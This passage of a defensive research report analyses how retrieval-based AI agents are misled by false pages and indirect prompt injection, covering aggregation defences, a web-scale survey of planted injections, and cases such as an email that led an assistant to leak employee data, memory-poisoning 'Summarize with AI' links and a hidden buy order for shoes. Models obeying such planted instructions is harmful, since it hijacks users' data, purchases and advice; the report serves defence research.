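The conditions for that result are demanding. With 20 documents, 4 of them false, one choice of the theorem's parameters allows the NLI model to miss about a quarter of the contradictions between honest and false answers, but requires that it wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than 1.6% of the time. Giri and colleagues found that NLI models sometimes report contradictions between texts that are merely about different things. The proof also assumes that the errors are independent,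 but an attacker could write several pages that all mislead the NLI model in the same way. In simulations with ten documents and more errors than the theorem allows, false documents rarely got into the largest group until there were more than about three of them.

The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained false statements. The first three columns show the share of 100 RealtimeQA questions answered correctly, and the last three show a model judge's scores out of 100 for 50 biographies.

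| Method | News, no attack | News, false text ranked first | News, false text ranked last | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, false text ranked first | Biographies, false text ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 45% | 55% | 81 | 75 | 73 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71% | 67% | 68% | 61 | 61 | 65 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80 | 79 | 80 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance when there was no attack, and it kept the biographies nearly intact. When the false text ranked first, it beat RobustRAG by three points, but with 100 questions that lead could be chance. The extra steps added less than half a second per question in tests with two smaller models.

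Another experiment suggests that contradiction checking only partly explains why the method works. Shen and colleagues reversed each of the NLI model's verdicts with a probability of 50%, which made the verdicts random. They ran this test on Mistral 7B with planted commands instead of false claims. With the injected text ranked last, Mistral answered 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 12% with no defence and 60% with the NLI model working normally. Most of the improvement must have come from other steps, perhaps discarding documents that don't answer the question and favouring highly ranked ones.

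### Trusting the search engine's ranking

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 samples of two documents each, choosing highly ranked documents more often. The model answers from each sample, and the system finds the largest group of answers that agree. With their settings, the top result among 50 has about a 10% chance of being picked each time a document is drawn, so a sample of two avoids it about 0.9² = 81% of the time. They calculate that if false documents carry 10% of the sampling weight, the chance that more than half of the 20 samples contain one is at most about 2%.

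In practice, a malicious top result reached the final selection for 61% of the questions. Many of the other documents were irrelevant and dropped out, which left the top result with far more weight than the calculation assumes. A malicious document in 25th place reached the final selection for 12% of the questions, and one in 50th place for less than 1%.

Whether this is good enough depends on how hard it is for an attacker to rank first. Shen and colleagues argue that the top positions are the hardest to reach because search engines have been hardened against manipulation for more than two decades. Xiang and colleagues took the opposite view a year earlier and ignored rankings and dates because attackers can manipulate both. The search results behind the FORGE benchmark support some caution, since the top result was often on a site where anyone can post.

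Shen and colleagues also designed one attack against their own method, wording the false answer so that the NLI model would be less likely to detect a contradiction. From the top position, this answer reached the final selection for 72% of the questions instead of 61%. Accuracy did not fall, because the softened wording also made the false answer less persuasive. One attack is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do, and they call for more tests of this kind.

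### Independent sources and copies

All of these methods count documents, but agreement between documents is strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose five sources each answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If five sources are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. If all five copied their answer from one origin, they err together, and the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single source. With partial copying, the error rate falls between these two figures.

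| Five sources, each wrong 20% of the time | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| All five independent | 5.8% |
| Two share an origin, three independent | 10.4% |
| Three share an origin, two independent | 20% |
| All five share an origin | 20% |

In the third row, the three copies always outvote the two independent sources. If the system recognised the copies and counted them as one source, it would have three independent votes, and its error rate would fall from 20% to 10.4%.

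The same calculation applies to attackers' pages, which are wrong on purpose. If one person publishes three pages under different names, RobustRAG counts that person's opinion as three votes. SearchGEO's fabricated pages succeeded most often when several of them seemed to agree.

Copies can easily slip into research too. To study attacks with several malicious documents, Shen and colleagues replaced irrelevant search results with reworded versions of the relevant ones. With 4 of 10 documents under the attacker's control, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. The legitimate documents were largely paraphrases of a few originals. This is a fair way to test an aggregation rule, but on the web the legitimate documents would probably have had fewer votes.

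### Detecting copies

Several clues can show that pages share an origin. Long runs of identical wording are the most obvious. Shared citations can also help, as when five reviews of a filter all link to the same press release. Ownership records may connect websites that look unrelated, and dates can show which page came first. Each clue sometimes has an innocent explanation, and an attacker can reword text, hide ownership or change a date.

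When two websites share an unusual error, one has probably copied the other. Shared correct values are weaker evidence of copying, because accurate sites agree anyway. Suppose two sites list technical details of water filters, each gets 20% of the details wrong, and each detail has ten equally likely wrong values. If the sites are independent, they will give the same wrong value for a detail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.004. If one copies the other, the probability is 0.2, which is 50 times higher. The probability that they agree on the correct value is 0.64 if they are independent and 0.8 if one copies the other, which is only 1.25 times higher.

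Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava used this idea in 2009 in a method for merging conflicting databases. Finding shared mistakes requires knowing which values are wrong, so their algorithm alternates between estimating which values are true and which sources copy from one another. The method needs many facts from each source. An agent that has fetched three new pages about one product has little to compare, and a new website has no history of errors.

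Newer methods for language models rely mainly on similarity between texts. *TrustRAG* converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts the documents into two clusters. PoisonedRAG's texts for a given question tend to have similar embeddings because they share a target and often come from the same model. TrustRAG removes the documents in a cluster if they are unusually close and also overlap in wording. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes a similar filter, noting that planted texts often share phrases or follow a template.

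Removing a cluster of similar pages is riskier than counting it as one source. Many honest websites repeat EPA's advice about lead filters in nearly the same words. A filter that removed them all would discard good advice, while one that counted them once would keep it. Shen and colleagues also doubt that false documents will form a separate cluster, because attackers have an incentive to make them resemble honest ones. In SearchGEO, the agreeing pages imitated different types of source, and a similarity filter would struggle with that variety.

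### The model's own knowledge

Clustering can't expose a single false document, because there is no group to find. *TrustRAG* therefore adds a stage in which the language model writes down relevant information from its training. The model compares this with the remaining documents, sets aside conflicting or irrelevant ones, and answers from whichever source it judges more reliable. The table shows the share of correct answers from Mistral Nemo 12B. The last three columns show results with one PoisonedRAG text per question.

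| Questions | No documents | Documents, no attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, clustering only | Attack, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 57% | 78% | 28% | 38% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | 70% | 69% | 42% | 46% | 67% |
| MS MARCO | 70% | 82% | 52% | 50% | 84% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the model's own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues expected clustering to do little here, since they designed it for attacks with several documents. But as the first two columns show, the model did as well on Natural Questions without documents as with them, so it could have resisted the attack by ignoring everything it retrieved. This is a weakness in the test, because a model asked about a filter that went on sale last month would have no such knowledge to use.

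This evaluation tested *TrustRAG* against four kinds of attack from other papers, so the results cover known techniques but not documents that an attacker tailors to *TrustRAG*.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, also rely on a model's knowledge, but they apply it to individual facts. Their system, whose name is confusingly close to ReliabilityRAG, breaks each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. A language model rates each statement's credibility from 0 to 10. The system combines this rating with a measure of how relevant the statement is to the question:

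reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. The system then links the best statements into a chain of reasoning, which suits questions that need facts from several documents.

Jiang and colleagues added one false document, written by a language model, to each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the right answer to 49.9% of the questions without the false document and 19.3% with it. ReliableRAG raised the 19.3% to 53.4% with ideal credibility scores, but only to 40.3% when a language model produced the scores. A simpler baseline that excludes suspect documents reached 38.6%. The quality of the credibility scores evidently matters more than how the system uses them. Because the language model rates credibility from the text alone, the same-text argument applies to its ratings.

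### Weighting sources by reputation

A majority vote treats every source alike, although some deserve more trust. Suppose one source is wrong 5% of the time and says yes, while two others, each wrong 20% of the time, say no. If the three are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.2 / 0.8)² = 19/16

The single good source has about a 54% chance of being right, even though it is outvoted. If a third ordinary source also contradicts it, that chance falls to 23%. Weighting sources by reliability can therefore let a correct minority prevail, if the error rates are accurate. Shen and colleagues describe RA-RAG, a system that estimates each source's reliability in advance and uses it in a weighted vote, but they note that nobody has shown it to withstand attacks.

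In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested a simpler scheme that multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source. They chose the weights by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for text posted by users, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

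The experiment used 10 questions and a collection of 120 health documents, 10 of which contained false or misleading medical claims. Weighting the search raised the share of relevant documents among the top five results from 48% to 72%. It had much less effect on false documents, whose share fell from 32% to 28%, or from 16 results to 14 across all the questions. For two questions, the weighted search returned one more false document than before.

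Even this small gain came under favourable conditions, because every false document was correctly labelled as AI-generated or user-generated text. When the researchers labelled false documents as coming from more reputable sources, the weights were less effective at suppressing them. The researchers acknowledge that the study is exploratory, with only ten questions.

Reputable websites that host users' text create a similar problem without anyone faking a label. If the system assigns one weight to a whole site, a dishonest review on a shop's site gets the same weight as the shop's own text. To avoid this, the system would have to identify who wrote each part of the page.

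Fixed weights also penalise honest newcomers. Suppose a new manufacturer's page matches a question about its filter with a similarity of 0.90. As an unknown source, it scores 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.315, little better than an AI-generated advertisement. A government page mostly about something else, with a similarity of 0.40, scores 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 and ranks higher.

### When the majority is wrong

The majority can be wrong even if nobody attacks the system. Suppose a certifier withdrew a filter's lead certificate last month. The certifier's register is correct, but four older reviews still describe the filter as certified. RobustRAG would follow the reviews. ReliabilityRAG would too, even if the register ranked first, because it uses rank only to choose between groups of equal size. Reputation weights wouldn't necessarily help. With the weights above, the register could count as 0.90 if the system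 treated it like a government page, while four blogs would total 2.00.

Identifying which source has the authority to settle a question is safer than favoring the newest pages. For a certificate, that source is the certifier, even if many blogs disagree. A system could give newer pages more weight on questions whose answers change over time, but always trusting them would make it easier to fool, because an attacker's pages are often the newest.

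Comparing sources cannot reveal an attack when the attacker supplied most of the relevant pages. Zhang and colleagues therefore study how to find the responsible texts after a user reports a false answer. Their system, RAGOrigin, takes the stored texts in order of similarity to the question and reruns the question on one batch after another, until enough batches no longer produce the false answer. It then scores each text in those batches by how closely it matches the question and how strongly it pushes the model towards the false answer, and separates the high-scoring texts from the rest. Zhang and colleagues report high accuracy against 15 attacks, including three they designed to evade the system. The method helps later users only if someone notices the error, and a person who buys the wrong water filter may never find out.

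### Comparing pages about water filters

Most of these experiments use questions with one correct answer, such as who runs a company. But someone who asks which water filter to buy may get ten honest pages that recommend ten different filters. If the NLI model treats different recommendations as contradictions, no two of the honest pages can be kept together, and there is no majority. If it doesn't, the invented brand is accepted as one more recommendation. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a consistent majority, which may not exist when a question has several valid answers. They suggest that a system could present the competing views or ask the user to clarify the question.

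Comparing sources fails differently on a narrower question, such as whether the invented brand's filter removes lead. Honest websites don't mention the brand, so the model answers "I don't know" from each of them, and the system drops them. Only the page with the invented test is left, so its answer wins the majority vote. If the agent required a second independent source, it would reject the invented test, but also any genuine test that only one source has reported.

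Comparing sources might work better on the wrong-certificate page than fact-checking its one claim. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both give the model the user's question along with each page. If the question is whether the filter removes lead, the model should answer "I don't know", because the page mentions only chlorine, taste and odour. The system would then discard the page. But the model might instead answer yes because of the word "certified". None of these studies tested pages that are accurate but leave out the fact the user needs, so how often a model would give each answer is unknown.

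## Observations from the live web and deployed products

Researchers wrote or edited most of the false pages in these experiments, so the results can't show how often agents encounter such pages in ordinary use. Other researchers have searched the live web for text aimed at AI systems, and companies and journalists have described attacks on real products. Only the searches produced large counts, and those were counts of planted commands rather than false claims.

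### A search of 1.2 billion pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the survey that searched for 3,963 known phrases, took most of its pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers collected phrases from earlier studies, blog posts and published attacks, then created variants by swapping in other verbs and nouns. They searched about half of the archive for October 2025, which came to 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is roughly a website.)

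A page can contain a listed phrase without being an attack, so two reviewers checked the matches, handling similar ones in groups. They rejected tutorials, news stories and other text that only discussed injections.

| | Matched a phrase | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 27,860 | 12,075 |
| Pages | 20,350 | 9,676 |
| Hosts | 999 | 285 |

On these figures, 57% of the matches were false alarms. The reviewers automatically accepted as real all 5,408 matches in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. Of the remaining matches, which were in the pages themselves, only about 30% were real injections. A page like the water filter security article is therefore a more typical match than one like the override page.

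About 1 page in 124,000 and 1 host in 87,000 contained a confirmed injection. The page count depends heavily on a few sites that repeat the same text. One wording, an instruction for the model to write a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Across the whole collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

In Common Crawl, 81% of the injections came from the site's operator. Another 18% were in material that other people supplied, such as job advertisements, and only 2% were in comments and similar posts. The 2% figure may be too low for the web as a whole, because Common Crawl contains little social media.

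The researchers also searched for the phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the collection to 15,387 injections. The additional cases help describe what people plant, but we can't use them to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers retrieved only pages that already contained a phrase.

### What the planted instructions are for

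The researchers sorted the injections by aim, and some of them have more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, person or website | 1,521 | 139 |
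| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these site owners seem to want AI systems to leave their pages alone. Someone who hides an instruction to print random numbers isn't trying to give a reader bad advice, and a user who saw the numbers would notice at once that something was wrong.

The reputation category is closest to misleading advice. It includes 1,040 injections that promote content or products and 502 that call for positive reviews. A single site accounts for 541 injections with instructions to treat its pages as the authoritative source on a subject, distrust all others and cite it. These combine an order with a claim about the site's authority. The survey found them because they also include a stock override phrase, but the claim alone would not have matched.

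### How often models obeyed

To test whether the injections work, the researchers picked 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

| Format | Model obeyed | Model failed to answer |
|---|---|---|
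| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text obeyed most often, at 8% of the time. The other groups of models obeyed 2.4 to 3.4% of the time in that format. Across all formats, the models obeyed in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

Plain text probably does worse because converting a page to text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. The researchers warn that the low rates for HTML and full responses partly reflect pages that were too long for some models to process, but that explains little of the overall difference. With the failed trials excluded, the models still obeyed only about 1.4% of the time with HTML and 0.3% with full responses.

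Closed-weight models pointed out the injection in 25% of trials, compared with 5% for small open models. In six trials, a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway.

These results measure how well existing injections, most of them crude, work on a simple summary task. Because each of the 100 injections was different, rare wordings counted as much as common ones, so 1.6% is not the chance that a randomly chosen injected page would succeed. An agent that can make purchases or send messages might behave differently.

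### Reports from Google and Palo Alto Networks

In April 2026, Google described a similar search of Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. As in the survey, most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and security articles.

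The injections that remained included pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, business promotion, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Some site owners also asked AI systems to add useful context to summaries, which Google considers benign. One of the more elaborate promotional injections seemed to come from an automated marketing tool.

Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no totals, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google expects attacks to grow. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI models and promotes their resistance to manipulation, but its finding that the attacks were mostly unsophisticated doesn't obviously serve that interest. Forcepoint, a security company, published its own evidence of web injections the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's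 *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) presents thirteen cases detected by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which Unit 42 is part of. One was a scam advertisement for "military" glasses. Hidden text on the page ordered AI systems to approve the advertisement and told them that a compliance team had already done so. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported real injection aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements, but it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working.

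Another case was closer to an attack by content. On a phishing site that imitated a betting company, visible footer text described the site as official and the only trusted source. Most of that text is false and could mislead a person as easily as a model.

Unit 42 also reports the most common aims of the injections, which were producing irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI moderation (9.5%). Without a total, 28.6% could mean 6 cases out of 21 or 6,000 out of 21,000. In the survey, destructive commands made up only about 1% of injections. The two groups found their pages in different ways, so neither set of percentages necessarily describes the web as a whole.

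Palo Alto Networks sells products that detect these attacks, and the article recommends several of them. This gives the company a reason to emphasise severe cases, although outsiders can check the websites it names.

The article is also a real counterpart to the water filter security article. It quotes many injections and opens with a note telling AI agents to treat them as educational and not to follow them. The note is a harmless instruction to an AI system, so flagging it would be over-defence.

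### The selection effect

A phrase search can count only the pages that contain its phrases. Suppose the web has several kinds of harmful page, with Nₖ pages of kind k, and the search finds a share sₖ of them. The expected count is then

C = Σ Nₖ × sₖ

For injections, sₖ is between 0 and 1, so the count is a lower bound. The pattern scanners in the tests described earlier caught between 14% and 73% of attacks. If the survey's list caught a share in that range, the 12,075 injections confirmed in Common Crawl would imply a true number between about 17,000 and 86,000. This range is only an illustration, because the survey used a much longer list and nobody has measured what share of the web's injections it catches. The researchers call their figures a lower bound for explicit, text-based injections.

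sₖ is zero for pages that make false claims without using any listed phrase, so the count would be the same however many such pages the archive contained. The survey would probably have counted only the override page among the five water filter pages, because the reviewers would have rejected the security article.

The search terms also affect what the injections seem to have in common. In the survey, 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task. The researchers conclude that people who plant injections prefer direct orders to subtle persuasion, and they advise developers to look for override patterns first. But many of their search terms were override phrases, so a high share of overrides was almost guaranteed. They caution that their conclusions apply only to the injections they collected. Google's finding of low sophistication has the same weakness, since a sophisticated attacker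 would be less likely to use a well-known phrase.

Trends are uncertain for the same reason. If everyone who now plants override phrases switched to false claims, the next phrase search would show a fall in attacks. To count misleading pages, researchers would have to collect a random sample of the pages that agents fetch, along with the users' questions, and check the claims on each page.

### Attacks by email

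In March 2026, OpenAI published a 2025 email attack that outside security researchers had reported to the company. The email, written as a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring, told the recipient's AI assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to what it called a compliance system.

The attack succeeded in 50% of tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source about a new employee process. That request matched the email's subject and encouraged the assistant to follow up on what it read. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials or the success rate for other requests, so 50% is not a general estimate of how often ChatGPT follows instructions in hostile emails.

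The case shows that an attack written like office correspondence could work on a widely used product, but not that anyone lost data to it. OpenAI also says that most attacks of this kind fail because the model refuses, but publishes no supporting figures. The company has an interest in presenting the attack as a problem that its other safeguards now contain.

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email could get past the injection classifier in Microsoft 365 Copilot and make the assistant leak internal data. The attack is known as EchoLeak.

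### Links that change an assistant's memory

Ordinary businesses also try to influence assistants. Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A website offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations.

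Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Promoters of free software for making the buttons advertise it as a way to increase a website's presence in AI memory.

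Microsoft was looking for requests that tried to change an assistant's memory, so all 50 inevitably contained commands and are not attacks by content. The most aggressive ones also included advertising copy about the product's features, which the assistant was supposed to store as fact.

The order arrives as the user's own message, so a scanner that checks only retrieved text would miss it. The damage would also come later, perhaps when the user asked for advice and the assistant fetched only honest pages, with no suspicious text for a scanner to find.

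Microsoft suggests searching links to AI assistants for terms such as "remember", "trusted source" and "citation". These terms are far too common to use for scanning whole web pages. They are more informative in a link that pre-fills a request to an assistant, although a user might have an honest reason to share a link containing them.

The report establishes that dozens of companies have tried this, but not how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft's example of an executive who signs a contract worth millions on poisoned advice is hypothetical. The company acknowledges that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours people had reported in Copilot. Microsoft makes Copilot and sells the security software it provides search queries for, so it benefits if customers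 take the threat seriously and believe Copilot is protected.

### Planted articles

Someone can plant a false claim in AI products simply by publishing an article. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC reporter Germain describes how he used his own website to get both products to tell people that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had received a tip that this method worked.

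Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, according to Futurism. The other chatbots sometimes said the article might be a joke, so Germain added a statement that it was not satire. They then seemed to take it more seriously. An unsupported assurance apparently had some effect, as with the comments in Cloudflare's test.

Germain chose a question that hardly anyone else had written about, so the assistants had no honest page that contradicted his. The same is true of the brand in the invented test. His experiment shows that one article can be enough when there are no competing pages, but not whether one article could change the answer to a question that many reliable pages address, such as whether NSF/ANSI 42 covers lead.

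More pages usually compete to answer commercial questions, but there is some evidence that promotional pages influence those answers too. Harpreet Chatha, who runs a search marketing consultancy, told the BBC that a company can publish a list of the best products in its field, put itself first, and probably get Google and ChatGPT to cite the list. He pointed to Google's AI results for the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey, which he said drew on promotional material. Chatha's clients pay for visibility in search results, so he knows the field but also has a reason to make the results sound easy to influence. A few chosen examples also can't show how often such lists fail to get cited.

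Other researchers invented a medical condition called bixonimania, which supposedly caused sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time, and published fake studies about it. Several popular chatbots then described it as real, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* points out that the chatbots accepted the information even though it was obviously wrong.

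*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* also reports that three researchers in India cited the fake studies as genuine in a paper in the medical journal *Cureus*, which retracted the paper after the hoax came to light. The citation is evidence that the false claim spread, which most reports of this kind lack, but on its own it doesn't show whether the researchers found the studies through a chatbot or in some other way.

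A chatbot can learn of an invented disease from a web search while it answers, or from its training data. A check on retrieved text could help only in the first case. Fact-checking might fail at first in both cases, because until the hoax became known, nobody had a reason to publish a denial that the disease existed.

Journalists and researchers who run such tests have an incentive to publish the ones that work. A reporter who planted ten articles and got one into an assistant's answers would have a good story, but a reporter whose ten articles all failed would probably not publish the result. Published successes therefore show that a method can work, but not how often it does.

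### Propaganda sites

Audits give a better idea of frequency because auditors choose the questions in advance and report all the answers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study of four chatbots, reported a much lower figure. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda websites. The study found that the chatbots tended to cite these sites when better sources had published little on the subject, much as chatbots relied on Germain's article about hot dogs.

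The choice of questions probably explains some of the difference. Some of NewsGuard's questions assumed the claim was true, and others were written as if by a user who wanted help spreading it. NewsGuard also sells its ratings to AI companies, which gives it an interest in showing that chatbots need them. Both audits measure answers to questions about known false claims, so neither percentage applies to everything people ask. The audits also can't establish that the network's owners set out to influence chatbots, since the articles could be meant for human readers.

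### A fake listing for shopping agents

Schlichtkrull's example of botbait was a marketplace listing designed to fool automated buyers. Unit 42 found a similar page on the live web offering "prototype" running shoes at half price for $45. The page included off-screen instructions for AI agents to buy the shoes immediately.

Unit 42 doesn't report that any agent bought them. The hidden text mentions a test, so the page may have been an experiment rather than a fraud. Google also found that many of the more alarming injections seemed to come from website owners who were experimenting or playing pranks.

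The hidden instruction makes the shoe page an indirect prompt injection. If the page's owner deleted the instruction and kept the discount offer, an agent could still buy the shoes because it treated the offer as genuine.

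## Costs, false alarms and what to do with a doubtful page

A check that flags only 1% of harmless pages can still be wrong about nearly every page it flags. Almost all the pages that agents fetch are harmless, so 1% of the harmless pages can far outnumber the attacks.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a company's agents fetch 1,000,000 pages a day, 1,000 of which contain injections, and its scanner detects 60% of those injections. The base rate of harmful pages is then 0.1%. Real detection rates vary widely. For attacks in documents, Biswas measured false negative rates from 22% to 97%.

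| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Injections flagged | 600 | 600 |
| Injections missed | 400 | 400 |
| Harmless pages flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 5.7% | 37.5% |

The share of flags that are right is the scanner's precision. If π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

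Catching more injections does little to make the flags more reliable. If a scanner caught all 1,000 injections but still flagged 1% of the harmless pages, only 9.1% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right with 60% of injections detected, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06%.

The true base rate may be much lower than 0.1%. The survey of Common Crawl confirmed an injection on about 1 page in 124,000, or about 8 in a million. At that rate, a scanner with a 1% false positive rate would be right about once in every 2,000 flags. The rate for a real service could be higher, because the survey could find only known phrases and agents don't fetch pages at random.

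False alarms also accumulate over the pages an agent reads for one task, as they do over the chunks of a long contract. If the agent reads 20 harmless pages and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18% at a false positive rate of 1% per page, and about 2% at 0.1%.

### What low base rates do to real detectors

Researchers usually test detectors on collections with far more attacks than an agent would meet. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that search an agent's tool-call records for signs of an attack. In the test sets that mixed attacks with normal behaviour, 16 to 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

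Abbasi and colleagues then tested detectors of their own. One gave a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 88% of the time. But if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, it would have raised 12.2 false alerts for every correct one, a precision of 7.6%. When only the proportion of difficult harmless sessions changed, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

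*PIDS-Bench* shows the same effect for detectors that read text. Its best fine-tuned detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on the main test. 89% of its flags would be right if there were nine harmless texts for every injection, but only 7% would be right if there were 999.

The benchmark also has 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, instructions to AI systems and related topics, like the water filter security article. A set of regular expressions flagged 22.9% of them but caught only 3.5% of the injections in the main test. The best fine-tuned detector flagged 31% of the harmless prompts that came from public collections. Raising its threshold would not have helped much, because in one training run 32% of the harmless security prompts scored above 0.9.

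The researchers added 419 harmless security texts to the training data. The false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on prompts they had written themselves, but stayed at 31% on prompts from the public collections. The added texts resembled the researchers' own prompts, so the detector seems to have learned their style rather than the general difference between discussing an attack and making one. The researchers chose all these prompts to be difficult, so the percentages don't estimate false alarms on ordinary web pages.

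### The price of checking a page

Pattern scanning is so cheap that OpenRouter doesn't charge for it. A small classifier can run on the developer's own server, so its cost depends on the hardware. If a server costs $1 an hour and scores 20 pages a second (both figures are illustrative), scoring a million pages costs about $14.

A developer who uses a model judge usually pays for every token. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, a quarter of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. A judge that reads 3,000 tokens and writes 50 would cost 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 cents per page. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model on the list OpenAI published in September, would cost about 0.03 cents per page. A judge that reasons at length before answering would cost more.

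Fact-checking also requires searches. Suppose a page contains five claims worth checking and the system runs three searches for each. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 searches, Brave charges $5 according to its *Getting started* page, and Google charges $14 after 5,000 free searches a month. At OpenAI's price, the 15 searches cost 15 cents. If each search returns 2,000 tokens, the model reads 33,000 tokens including the page, which adds 6.6 cents. Writing 1,500 tokens of questions and verdicts adds 1.5 cents, for a total of 23.1 cents.

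| Check | Price per page | Price for 1,000,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern scan | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Small classifier | 0.0014 cents | $14 |
| Judge, GPT-6 Luna | 0.03 cents | $325 |
| Judge, GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.65 cents | $6,500 |
| Fact-check, GPT-6 Luna and Brave | 7.9 cents | $79,000 |
| Fact-check, GPT-6.2 Sol and OpenAI's search | 23.1 cents | $231,000 |

The most expensive fact-check in the table works out at 4.6 cents per claim, within the range of 1.6 to 7 cents that Ullrich and Drchal's costs imply for claims with images. Searches make up 95% of the cost of the cheaper fact-check, so a cheaper model could barely reduce it. If an agent fact-checked ten pages for one question, the checks would add $2.31 to an answer that would otherwise cost about 8 cents.

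The delay may bother users more than the price bothers developers. Syftly's *Cheapest web search API* (2026), a comparison page and a weak source, lists 0.67 seconds for a Brave search. At that speed, fifteen searches in a row would take about 10 seconds, though a system could run them simultaneously. A whole fact-check can take much longer. The 2025 AVeriTeC winner needed 54 seconds per claim.

A service can spread the cost of a fact-check over many users, because whether a laboratory tested a filter doesn't depend on who asks. If agents fetch the page with the invented test 1,000 times, one fact-check costs about 0.02 cents per visit. The service would have to repeat the check from time to time, in case a certifier had withdrawn a certificate. It would also have to check for omissions again with each new question.

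### Checking only what matters most

Triage by stakes means reserving the expensive checks for questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm. Suppose, again for illustration, that 5,000 of the million pages are misleading, and that 1,000 of those are among the 10,000 pages agents fetch for high-stakes questions. Suppose also that a fact-check catches 60% of misleading pages and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones.

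| | Fact-check every page | Fact-check only the 10,000 high-stakes pages |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $231,000 | $2,310 |
| Misleading pages caught | 3,000 | 600 |
| Misleading pages passed | 2,000 | 4,400 |
| Honest pages flagged | 99,500 | 900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 2.9% | 40% |

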